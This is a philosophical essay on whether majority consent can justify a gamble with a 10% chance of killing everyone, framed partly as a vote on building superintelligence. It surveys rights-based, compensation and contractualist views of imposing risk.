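# Whether the agreement of those affected makes it permissible to impose large risks on everyone

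## The question and its terms

Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. Driving to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, and running a chemical plant endangers people on a larger scale. Moral philosophers ask when it is wrong to impose such risks. One familiar answer is that agreement can make a risk permissible, as when a patient consents to surgery. But some decisions expose everyone alive to the same danger at once. May one person, company or state take such a risk, and does it become permissible if most of the people whose lives are at stake agree to it?

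Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, writes that a central question in public debates on risk is whether an exposed person's consent justifies imposing the risk. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, held that centralized decisions which impose risks need a justification, and that the consent of the people affected is the most promising one. Because he thought nobody could obtain the actual consent of very large numbers of people, he looked for other kinds of consent and described three models of it. The more a model could justify, the more controversial it was.

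### Risks, gambles and stakeholders

A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of "risk". One is the probability of an unwanted event. Another is the event's expected value, its probability multiplied by its severity, which is often measured in deaths. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced the second of these into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

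The probability and severity of a risk don't capture everything that matters morally. Throwing a brick from a high building onto a person differs morally from throwing it without first checking whether anyone is below, and according to the encyclopedia entry, a probability calculation probably cannot express the difference. Probability and severity also don't show whether a person agreed to a risk. They may be the same for a risk that a woman takes for herself, a risk that others impose and she accepts, and a risk that others impose against her will.

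Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) examines what could be wrong with imposing one. One popular answer is that risk is itself a harm, for instance because it frustrates a person's preference not to be in danger. This matters for gambles that will probably turn out well, because anyone who thinks the gamblers did wrong even if everybody survives has to explain the wrong without appealing to deaths.

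A unilateral gamble is a risk to many people that one actor or a small group decides to take. The stakeholders are all those whose lives or interests the gamble could affect, and they are often not the people who decide. Munthe (1997) writes that if Swedes and Danes choose to run a certain risk, that is their own affair, but the citizens of the other states around the Baltic have no choice and bear an extra risk that they never asked for. A referendum held only in Sweden and Denmark would not show that these citizens agreed. When the gamble is with human survival, the stakeholders include at least everyone alive.

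### The 90/10 example

Suppose a project has a 90% chance of bringing great benefit to everyone and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If nobody carries it out, life goes on much as it does now.

The web page *should we build asi* presents the example as a global ballot on whether to build artificial superintelligence. In the good outcome, medicine has cured all diseases, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. In the bad outcome, every human dies. Experts build the system only if a majority votes yes. The writer Calum Chace has put a similar choice to live audiences, with a "Big Red Button" that brings either long life and prosperity or extinction. He tells them he cannot give the probability of extinction but estimates it at between 2% and 25%.

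With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths in the 90/10 example is 8 billion × 0.10, or 800 million. Chace's range would run from 160 million to 2 billion. Assuming a single known probability is a large simplification, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk points out that almost all real decisions rest on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. But the assumption removes disagreement about the odds, so any remaining disagreement is about what people may do given those odds.

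The figure of 800 million deaths is an average of two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: either nobody dies or 8 billion people do. The risk is correlated, meaning that people come to harm together or not at all. If a pollutant instead killed each person independently with a probability of one in ten, each person's chance of death and the expected toll would be the same. But the actual toll would almost certainly fall within about 100,000 of 800 million, and some 7.2 billion people would survive and be able to hold somebody responsible.

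Many people would find the correlated gamble worse than the pollutant, but comparing expected deaths does not support that opinion. In the encyclopedia entry's example, which uses smaller numbers, a person might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. She would accept twice the expected deaths (0.001 against 0.0005) to avoid the larger disaster. Anyone who values lives equally and simply maximizes expected value must call her preference a mistake, although it looks like ordinary caution to many people.

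A gamble can be judged ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the result, or ex post, by how people actually fare. The pollutant and the 90/10 project are alike ex ante, because they expose each person to the same chance of death. They differ ex post. The pollutant divides people into survivors and victims, and the victims can object that they died for other people's benefit, whereas in the 90/10 project everybody wins or everybody dies. Philosophers who want policies to be justifiable to each person disagree about which standpoint to take. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), by Sune Holm, defends the ex post standpoint as tenable, while granting that it seems to forbid many activities that most people think permissible and valuable.

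If all 8 billion people vote on the risk and 60% vote in favour, 4.8 billion have agreed to it and 3.2 billion have voted against it. (Real electorates leave out children, so fewer people would actually have agreed.) The expected deaths among those who voted no would be 320 million.

### Permissible, legitimate, wise

It is easy to confuse whether such a project is permissible, wise or legitimate. It is permissible if morality allows it, and wise if its prospects are good enough to justify the risk. Legitimacy concerns whoever makes the decision. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, describes it as a ruling organization's standing to exercise its authority and power.

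A lucky result does not prove any of the three. Suppose an unreinforced bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a very heavy load, the people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the load gets across. Hardly anyone would conclude that they decided well.

Whether a policy is good and whether it is legitimate are separate questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the political philosopher Philip Pettit calls a state just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can have either quality without the other. Similarly, a private laboratory might correctly judge that the 90/10 project is worth the risk and still have no right to impose that risk on 8 billion people. A world assembly with a proper mandate might approve a project that isn't worth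 the risk. Even a wise project with a proper mandate might wrong the people who refused, if no assembly can override a person's claim not to be put in mortal danger.

"Legitimate" also has a purely descriptive sense, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in its authority. A survey can establish this kind of legitimacy, but more is needed to show that the belief is correct.

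### Forms of endorsement

Endorsement covers any form of agreement to a gamble by its stakeholders, and the forms differ a great deal in what they demand.

Individual consent is one person's informed and voluntary permission. It is most firmly established in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how it replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best during the twentieth century. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who approaches a bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. The driver can get consent by asking his three passengers.

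Unanimity means that every stakeholder gives this permission. In the taxi example, three people must agree. In the 90/10 example, 8 billion must agree, and any one of them can stop the project. If ordinary life required unanimity, any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in her town, a difficulty known as the problem of paralysis. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would effectively ban projects that affect many people, and that anything less leaves some people exposed to effects they never agreed to.

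A majority vote is a much weaker requirement. In its classic defence, John Locke argued that people who join together under one government thereby bind themselves to the majority's decisions. This defence depends on their having joined, and no such compact includes all of humanity. Häggström nevertheless thinks that artificial intelligence companies need collective democratic consent for their plans, through elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

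Approval by representatives or experts moves the decision to a smaller group. Representatives can claim a mandate, but experts can justify deciding for others only by what they know. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates the question of who should evaluate a risk from the question of when it is acceptable to impose one on society, which counts against relying on experts alone. An engineer may know that the chance of disaster is 10% without having any special knowledge of whether 10% is too much. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports that the risk analyst Chauncey Starr concluded from this that it is a mark of an autocratic society when technical experts go beyond assessing risks and take up decision-making positions.

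Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asked them. Immanuel Kant used a test of this type for laws, requiring only that all individuals could have consented to them. Hypothetical consent is attractive as a justification for very large gambles because it can cover 8 billion people without a ballot, but nobody has actually agreed to anything. The philosopher John Simmons objects that theories of this kind confuse showing that an institution is morally justified with showing that it has authority over particular people. He argues that only actual consent can establish that authority. David Estlund disagrees, holding that a refusal to consent to authority is invalid under certain conditions, so authority can sometimes bind people who never accepted it.

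### What endorsement might do

People who appeal to agreement in defence of a gamble may have any of four effects in mind.

Endorsement might waive a claim. A surgeon's patient has a right not to be cut, and by consenting she gives it up for that operation. Endorsement might also confer authority, as an election gives a government the right to decide matters the voters never considered. It might be evidence that the gamble is good, because many people who have examined and approved a proposal are unlikely to have all missed something. And it might show what people want, which anyone trying to benefit them has reason to know.

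These effects often arrive together, and in the surgeon's case nobody needs to separate them. With larger groups they come apart:

- A waiver covers only the person who gives it, so 4.8 billion yes votes leave the claims of the other 3.2 billion where they were.
- Authority can pass to a body that then decides badly, so a proper mandate is no proof that the gamble is a good one.
- Agreement is weak evidence when everyone has relied on the same mistaken report, even if every one of them sincerely wants the project.
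- A poll can show that people want an outcome without their having given anybody permission to pursue it, or the right to decide.

The difference between agreement as a waiver and agreement as evidence is clearest in medicine. A competent patient's refusal binds her doctor even when refusing is bad for her health, and her consent permits an operation that another doctor would advise against. Her decision does not get this authority from being good evidence about medicine. A majority vote, by contrast, may be reasonable evidence about a proposal's merits, and it certainly reveals something about what people want, but it cannot waive the minority's rights unless some further principle gives the majority that power.

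### What existential stakes change

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition is contested. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value and rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. The 90/10 example avoids most of that dispute because its bad outcome is everyone's death. Four features distinguish such a gamble from a dangerous factory or an experimental drug.

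Nobody can opt out of a risk imposed on everyone. A taxi passenger can get out before the bridge, and a family that distrusts a chemical plant can sometimes move, if at some expense, but the 3.2 billion people who voted no have nowhere to go. The 4.8 billion who voted yes cannot run the gamble only among themselves, so a veto would deprive them of the benefit. Someone with a fatal illness that the project would cure would then die of it. How far her loss weighs against the danger to the others depends on whether withholding a rescue is as serious as imposing a risk of death, and moral theories disagree about that.

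Some rights theorists accept that an act may override a person's right so long as the infringement creates a duty to compensate them. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with this proposal even for everyday risks. After extinction, nobody would be left to give or receive compensation. Compensation in advance is still possible, and a defender of the project could say that the 90% chance of great benefit provides it. But compensation in advance works like one side's offer in a bargain, and 3.2 billion people have turned the bargain down.

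No one can reverse the bad outcome of the 90/10 project or learn from it. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers had tested them with dummies of many body types. The bags still injured many people, and the engineers substantially reduced the injuries by studying real accidents. Much of modern safety relies on approval that can be corrected in this way. A yes vote on the 90/10 project could not be corrected after a bad outcome, because no voters would be left to change their minds.

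Future people cannot give or refuse permission before the project begins, and whether they should have any part in the vote is a further dispute. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, based on conservative assumptions, of 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people on Earth. On that figure, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10<sup>15</sup> lives, more than a million times the 800 million expected deaths among the living. Häggström now considers this calculation an impractical detour, since the deaths of people now alive are reason enough for action. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count, would leave out the larger number.

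## Rights and individual consent

In the 90/10 example, the 3.2 billion people who voted no might object that everyone has a right not to be killed, and that nobody may take a one in ten chance of killing them. Few people dispute that right, but it is less clear that it includes a right not to be put at risk of being killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation, and he could not find a principled answer.

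### How small a chance counts

The simplest answer is that any chance counts, but this leads back to the problem of paralysis. A man making toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour, although the odds are perhaps one in billions. If the neighbour has a right against every risk of death, he needs her permission to make toast, just as he needs it to drive past her house.

Judging acts by their results doesn't solve the problem. In her essay "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, describes an act that is wrong even though it harms no one. A man finds a pistol on a table, doesn't know whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger.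 The magazine is empty, so his companion was never in danger. The man still acted wrongly, because any reasonable person would have had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. For Steigleder, what people may do depends on what they can know when they act.

An obvious repair is to count a risk as a rights violation only above some threshold. Nozick considered setting the threshold by expected harm. But in the natural-rights tradition he worked in, stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so the tradition provides no minimum harm from which to derive a threshold. A threshold of one penny would be far too low. If a woman values her life at ten million dollars, or a billion cents, a one in a billion chance of death is an expected loss of one cent, and her neighbour's toaster already imposes that much risk on her.

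Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, shows that a threshold fails even if somebody can justify a particular number. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A man takes 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, loads one chamber of one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. Her chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so on this view the man has not violated her rights. Yet a bystander could surely use force to stop him, and a court could punish him.

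Thresholds also give people an incentive to spread risk across more people. In a case that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a one in a thousand chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The river is far more dangerous overall, since the chance that somebody is harmed is nearly two in three. But if the threshold lies between one in a thousand and one in a million, only dumping the chemical in the pond violates anyone's rights.

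McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, returned to the view that imposing any risk on someone infringes a right. He denied that rights are absolute, so his view does not forbid all everyday activities that carry risk. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a drug from another person's stockpile to save her own life, even though this infringes the owner's rights. Likewise, people may impose everyday risks on others if their reasons are good enough. Smith objects that rights have little value if a reason as trivial as wanting toast can outweigh a neighbour's right.

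Smith proposes a measure of risk apart from probability, which is whether the harm would be a normal outcome of the act, one that needs no special explanation. If the man with 100,000 revolvers kills the stranger, nobody has to ask what went wrong, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in that one. If a toaster kills the neighbour, there must have been faulty wiring or a gas leak, and somebody probably failed to raise the alarm. Smith argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of the first kind, however improbable the harm.

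None of this helps to defend the 90/10 project, which amounts to Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver pointed at everyone. The risk in ordinary roulette, one in six, is not much worse. Any threshold low enough to rule out roulette with a few more chambers than the usual six would rule out the project too. The project also fails Smith's test, because the example treats extinction as one of the two ways the project can turn out. The paralysis problem is a reason to doubt that people have a right against all risks, including the tiny risk from making toast, but a 10% chance of killing everybody is far larger.

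The dispute does matter for smaller probabilities. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected deaths would be 8,000, and each person would face the same danger as someone living beside the river. The project would violate no rights if the threshold were one in 500,000. McCarthy would count 8 billion infringements and ask whether the benefits were good enough to justify them. Smith's answer would depend on how the disaster could come about. If several independent safeguards would have to fail first, the project's builders could claim that extinction was an abnormal outcome, whatever its probability. That looks like a weakness in Smith's account, since a string of abnormal failures can still be fairly likely. Smith doesn't want to give up probability altogether, and suggests that people may have a right against both kinds of high risk.

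### Paying for the danger

Compensation is the other proposed way to avoid paralysis. Nozick lists three policies for risky acts: a society can prohibit them, permit them if the actor compensates those who are harmed, or permit them if the actor compensates everyone put at risk. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm found practical problems with both thresholds and compensation, and concluded that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

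Any scheme that pays only the victims of a risk has difficulty compensating people who die. Nozick suggests that a person could sell, while alive, the right to whatever her estate would receive if a risk killed her. A company would buy many such rights and pay her upfront, based on the probability that it would later collect. But if the risk is extinction, no company would survive to collect. A buyer who understood this would offer nothing for the right, so the scheme fails even as a way of paying people beforehand.

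Paying everyone directly before the project begins avoids this trouble, and it doesn't depend on showing that risk is itself a harm. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, notes McCarthy's view that people can owe compensation for a risk that harms nobody. The difficulty is agreeing on a price. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave a person glad that the thing happened, from market compensation, which is the sum she would have accepted in a negotiation beforehand. Market compensation is usually higher, and he thinks the best way to discover it is to negotiate. If the builders would pay at most a million dollars for someone's agreement and she would accept no less than two million, they can't reach a deal. Some of the 3.2 billion may not agree for any sum.

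Nozick did allow some acts without prior permission, provided that the actor compensates the victim afterwards and that asking first is impossible or extremely expensive. Nobody may know who the victim will be, for example, or she may be in a monastery under a six-month vow of silence. But he expressly excludes cases in which she has refused. Before a global vote, the builders of the 90/10 project could say that they had no means of asking 8 billion people. Oddly, holding the vote removes that excuse, because they have then asked everyone and know that 3.2 billion refused.

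### The wrong in a risk that harms nobody

If the 90/10 project succeeds, its opponents still have to explain how anyone wronged them. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, starts from a smaller case of the same kind, in which a woman he calls Shooter plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, Target. The gun doesn't go off, Target never notices, and Shooter never does it again. Nearly everyone thinks she did something seriously wrong.

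One explanation is that Shooter harmed Target by frustrating her desire not to be in danger. Critics have raised a dilemma for this explanation. If a person's actual desires decide what harms her, she may have foolish ones, or may even want the danger. If only fully informed desires count, the risk disappears, because a fully informed person would know whether the gun was going to fire. Bowen thinks this dilemma can be answered, since someone may know everything relevant about the gun beforehand without knowing whether it will fire. He rejects the explanation on other grounds, and concludes that risk is either never harmful in itself or harmful only in a small range of cases. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* reaches a similar conclusion. The distress that a risk causes can be a harm, but only some risks cause distress, and Target felt none because she was asleep.

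The legal philosopher Stephen Perry gave a more radical reason for denying that risk is a harm. Suppose that a toxin at work makes a quarter of the men exposed to it ill. In Steigleder's summary of Perry's argument, each man either has the characteristics that let the toxin act or lacks them. The 25% figure describes the group and other people's ignorance about its members, and makes no difference to what happens to any one man. Claire Finkelstein, another legal philosopher, disagrees. Steigleder accepts that in a case like one of hers, where an airline lets a full plane take off with defects that could bring it down, every passenger is already worse off. On Perry's view, if facts that nobody can discover already determine that the 90/10 project will succeed, it endangers no one in any sense that could amount to harm. The builders may still wrong people by acting in ignorance of those facts,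 as the man with the unloaded pistol did.

If frustrated desires do explain the wrong, majority approval does not remove it. A woman who wants no part in the gamble has her desire frustrated just as much when 60% of her fellow citizens disagree as when 10% do. Someone who wants the gamble, or doesn't mind it, suffers no such frustration, so the vote shows roughly how many people the project would harm.

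John Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing risk as a loss of autonomy. Bowen reads him as holding that risk is harmful, while Steigleder reads him as denying it. Oberdiek compares risks to hidden traps in a field. A walker who misses them all has still had fewer safe paths than she thought, and he thinks people have an interest in not losing acceptable options in this way. Steigleder objects that a worker who is immune to a toxin seems to lose no options when exposed to it, though exposing him is wrong. Steigleder adds that a well-marked hole in the pavement removes options without wronging anybody, which suggests that the danger matters rather than the lost options.

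Oberdiek's account fits the 90/10 project better than it fits the toxin. The dissenters can't opt out, so they lose every safe path. Voting gives each of them one vote in 8 billion but doesn't give them a safe path. A defender of voting could reply that having a say is also a form of autonomy. But Oberdiek has a different form in mind, and people who lost the vote would have to agree that having a say makes up for losing their safe paths.

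A different explanation appeals to domination, which political philosophers understand as living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. Shooter decided on a whim whether Target would wake up in the morning. This would be wrong even if it left Target no worse off and closed off none of her options. Steigleder gives weight to a similar inequality between the person who creates a risk, who can decide whether to act, and the people exposed to it, who can only wait. This is one of his reasons for treating imposing risks as forbidden until someone justifies it.

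Majority approval could affect whether imposing a risk counts as domination. A private laboratory that risks everyone's life on its own authority dominates 8 billion people. If it must win a vote first, and would stop if it lost, its power is no longer unchecked. But the minority may then be at the mercy of the majority, which can expose it to a one in ten chance of death whenever it finds the odds acceptable. Whether this is also domination depends on what limits the majority's power, and a vote that can decide anything gives the minority little protection.

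### Consent and the veto

Consent removes these wrongs for the person who gives it. If Target had agreed to the game while awake and in her right mind, many people would still think Shooter reckless, but Target could hardly complain that Shooter had violated her rights. Nozick observes that fear is no objection to a system that lets people cross someone's boundaries only with permission, because anyone who is afraid can refuse.

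Informed consent may not carry over from medicine to projects that affect everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent contrasts it with democracy, which people often defend on the ground that many heads are wiser than one. Informed consent lets a single patient, who is not an expert, veto an intervention. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a medical decision typically involves one patient.

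The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent, as used in medicine, does not work for decisions that affect large groups. It gives each person a veto, and he doesn't think it realistic to give one to everybody affected by a bridge or a factory. A company that lets the majority decide instead is no longer asking for consent in the medical sense, because a patient's refusal still stands when other patients agree to the operation. He also points out that planners often cannot identify exactly who will be affected. And he thinks a request for consent comes too late, because it asks the public to accept or reject a finished proposal when they should have helped shape it and work out the alternatives. He still sees a role for informed consent where a company deals with individuals, such as its customers and employees.

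These objections don't all apply to a gamble with extinction. Among people now alive, at least, there is no doubt about who is affected. The veto is also less absurd here than for bridges. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) reports that Hansson rejects actual consent as a general rule because, in a complex society, everybody's actions have small effects on many other people, and these add up. But a veto limited to projects with a substantial chance of killing everybody would not block driving, factories or nearly all of medicine.

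Even with so narrow a veto, somebody among 8 billion people will refuse out of malice or confusion, or to be paid for changing their mind. If the project were a nearly safe way of deflecting an asteroid, it would be hard to accept that one such person could condemn everyone else. The 3.2 billion refusals in the example are harder to dismiss, because they can't all be put down to spite or blackmail.

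Hansson's objection to finished proposals is his strongest here. Voters on the 90/10 ballot can only accept the project as it stands or reject it. If they had taken part from the start, they might have asked for another twenty years of safety work, or for a version that cured fewer diseases but carried only a 1% risk. A yes vote doesn't show that anyone preferred a 10% risk to those alternatives, because they weren't on the ballot.

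### Risks in fair exchange

If unanimous consent is too strict a requirement, people might instead accept risks from one another as part of a general exchange. Nozick discusses such a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which each person lets others impose normal risks of death on her and gains the right to impose such risks on them. For example, a cyclist accepts the danger from lorries because they bring her food, and a lorry driver accepts whatever dangers the cyclist's work creates for him. Nozick finds the arrangement roughly fair, but not to children, who can die from these risks before they have benefited comparably from imposing their own.

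Hansson's alternative to consent develops this idea. He starts from a presumption that nobody may expose a person to risk, then asks when other considerations override it. According to Rogers and colleagues, his answer is that the risk must be part of a wider social practice that benefits her, that keeps aiming at justice, and that she in fact accepts by using what it offers. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everybody in her position can have without destroying the benefits. Road traffic is the standard example. The justice condition is meant to exclude arrangements such as dangerous, badly paid work, which may leave workers slightly better off than unemployment would while their employers take nearly all the gains.

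A majority vote matters more on Hansson's view than on the consent model. Hansson doesn't require a veto, since a veto would destroy the benefits of most practices, and an equal vote could meet his demand for equal influence. A vote decided by a 60% majority after a fair campaign may give each person about as much influence as is possible among 8 billion people.

His other condition is harder to meet. The dissenters haven't accepted the 90/10 project by using its advantages, because it has none until the gamble is over. The project also isn't obviously part of a practice. In road traffic, people take and impose small risks for decades, and someone who bears more than her share this year may bear less later. A single gamble with everyone's life leaves no time for the risks to even out. Its defenders could describe it as part of technological progress, from which the dissenters have all benefited,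 but then anyone who had ever taken an antibiotic would have accepted whatever a laboratory chose to do next. When Rogers and colleagues applied the criteria to breast screening, genome testing and a guideline on blood pressure, they found it difficult to say where one practice ended and another began.

Steigleder tries to keep a right against risk without using thresholds. He argues that every person has a right that others not expose her to relevant harm without sufficient reason. He also argues that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because banning all such acts would sacrifice the freedom of those who act to the safety of everyone else. People may therefore generally impose what he calls F-risks, or risks to freedom. These include moderate harms that normally don't happen, damage that the actor can fully make good, and grave dangers to single persons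 that the actor can keep under control, as a careful driver can. He calls all other risks W-risks, or risks to well-being, and forbids them unless there is a special justification. A risk that could kill a great many people is always a W-risk, even if it appears controllable.

He allows three kinds of justification. The 90/10 project could try each of them:

- The people affected may agree. Steigleder means direct and explicit agreement, informed and voluntary, by those who bear the risk. The 3.2 billion have not given it.
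- Protecting someone's more important right may justify endangering a less important one. He thinks that a very good chance of saving many people might even justify a smaller risk of grave harm to others, but only in emergencies.
- A risky practice may be the only way to avoid greater risks. Each person's rights must then be better protected with the practice than without it, and society must act as an insurer for those whom it harms.

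The last of these explains why Steigleder can accept power grids and financial markets, which endanger people who never agreed to them. It does not extend to the 90/10 project, because life without the project would go on much as it does now. The gamble therefore averts no greater danger to people in general, and if it fails, there is no society left to pay out on the insurance. He also rules out imposing risks on some people merely to improve the opportunities of others, so a majority could not justify the project by its wish to be richer.

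### When refusing is dangerous too

A supporter of the project can answer that if it does not go ahead, people will die of diseases it would have cured. If there are more than 800 million of them, blocking the project leads to more deaths on average than allowing it. The dissenters demand that their own lives not be risked without their consent, but if they block the project, they leave sick people to die who never consented to that.

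*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) cites Christian Munthe, who rightly observes that precautions against one danger always create some dangers of their own. A theory that counted the risks of acting and ignored those of waiting would be biased. Rights theorists deny only that the two kinds of risk have the same moral weight.

Dissenters can appeal to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think it worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out, and Bowen mentions the view that rights against being harmed are stronger than rights to be rescued from equally bad harms. If the project goes ahead and fails, its builders will have killed the dissenters, whereas if the dissenters stop it, the patients will die of disease, as they would have if nobody had thought of the project. A duty to rescue may require someone to spend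 money or ruin his clothes, but few people believe it requires him to accept a one in ten chance of death for himself and his children.

But refusal can be worse than this suggests, because the dissenters may not simply stand aside. They may ask a government to close the laboratory, and stopping someone else's rescue is usually worse than failing to attempt one. A man who cuts the rope that a lifeguard has thrown to a swimmer has killed the swimmer. The laboratory's case is different because its rescue endangers the dissenters' own lives. If the lifeguard had tied the other end of the rope round the man's neck without asking, the man would be allowed to cut it, and he would not be a murderer if the swimmer died.

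Nozick's remarks about compensation support the man with the rope. He considers the claim that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those who lose by the ban. The claim has some appeal when an epileptic is barred from driving and has to pay for taxis, though he might never have hurt anyone, but none when someone stops another person from playing Russian roulette on her. Nozick says the same of residents who stop a factory from using an efficient but very dangerous process. On this reasoning, the dissenters owe the project's builders nothing. The patients are in a different position because they are not the ones imposing the risk. Steigleder holds that people can have a right to assistance, so those who block the gamble may well have a duty to support safer medical research and bear some of its cost.

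The purpose of the gamble also matters. Knutsson compares two drivers who speed through a town, slightly endangering pedestrians. One is taking an injured stranger to hospital to spare him a life of chronic pain, while the other only wants to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson accepts the first and condemns the second, because it imposes a risk of grave harm for a pure benefit, one that relieves nothing bad. He doubts that positive value exists at all, which many readers will find hard to believe, but the contrast between the drivers doesn't depend on that. Curing disease is like the drive to hospital, whereas making everyone richer than today's richest person would mostly be a pure benefit for people who are already comfortable. Knutsson accepts even the drive to hospital only because the added danger is marginal, and Steigleder would let the driver exceed the speed limit only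 as far as he can still control the car. A 10% chance of killing everyone in town meets neither condition.

The reply becomes much stronger if the world is already in danger. Suppose there were a 20% chance of extinction without the project and a 10% chance with it. The project would make each dissenter safer, and it would be misleading to say that the builders had imposed a risk on her. Rights theorists can accept this. Steigleder permits risks that are unavoidable in preventing greater ones, and Smith points out that even Nozick, who came close to treating rights as absolute, left open whether someone may infringe them to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". But the builders would have to show that the 20% was real, and that no slower or safer project would reduce it. If they could show both, they would have a justification even against people who had voted no, and a 60% majority would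 not strengthen it.

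## Justification to each person

The builders of the 90/10 project might try to show that the 3.2 billion people who voted no have no reasonable objection to it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this kind of justification the test of how people may treat one another. Beard and Kaczmarek quote his definition in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020), which is that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject for informed, unforced, general agreement". They take this to mean that a principle must be justifiable to each person.

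Contractualists consider only personal objections. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that a woman can object to a principle because of what it does to her, but she can't add other people's burdens to her own or appeal to the general good. Contractualists find the strongest objection any one person has to each option, then choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists save Ann because nobody with a headache has an objection as strong as hers, whereas a utilitarian would let her die if there were enough headaches.

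This rule takes away the advantage a majority usually gets from its numbers. If 4.8 billion people each stand to gain a little from a project and one person stands to lose a great deal, her objection prevails.

Ann's case involves no uncertainty. When an act only risks harm, contractualists disagree about whether a person's objection should be based on her prospects beforehand (ex ante) or on what eventually happens to her (ex post).

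### Three vaccines

Johann Frick defended the ex ante answer in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), using a case of mass vaccination. A virus will kill one million children unless doctors vaccinate them, and the doctors can choose only one vaccine:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
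- The selective vaccine is certain to protect 999,000 children completely and certain to fail the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already name.

The doctors should expect about 1,000 deaths from either the risky vaccine or the selective one. But on the ex ante view, a child's objection to a risk of death is only as strong as her objection to certain death multiplied by the probability that she will die. A 0.1% chance of death gives a child a weaker objection than the certain loss of a leg's use does, and the strongest objection belongs to a child whom the selective vaccine is certain not to protect. Frick therefore prefers the risky vaccine to the paralysing one, and the paralysing one to the selective one.

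In his main argument, Frick considers one child alone. In Rüger's version, full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 for certain. The risky vaccine gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, on average, so anybody who cared only about her would choose it. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children, and Frick concludes that the doctors can justify the risky vaccine to every child.

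This reasoning relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative. Under this principle, a gamble that improves everyone's prospects is better than the safe option, even if it is certain that some people will end up worse off.

Aaron James and Rahul Kumar also defend ex ante contractualism. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but changed his position in 2013, crediting an early version of Frick's article. The ex ante view is attractive partly because the ex post view threatens to bring back the problem of paralysis. Air travel and bridge building are certain to kill somebody eventually, and no single person's inconvenience at going without them is as serious as a death.

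### Victims without names

There are also strong cases for the ex post view. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagined a hundred labourers about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, which one of them is certain to hit. The only villager who can remove the mine would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the explosion. Each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, so on the ex ante view his objection is only a tenth as strong as the villager's, and she may refuse to remove the mine. Moreau thinks this is a mistake, because not knowing who will be injured is no reason to discount the injury.

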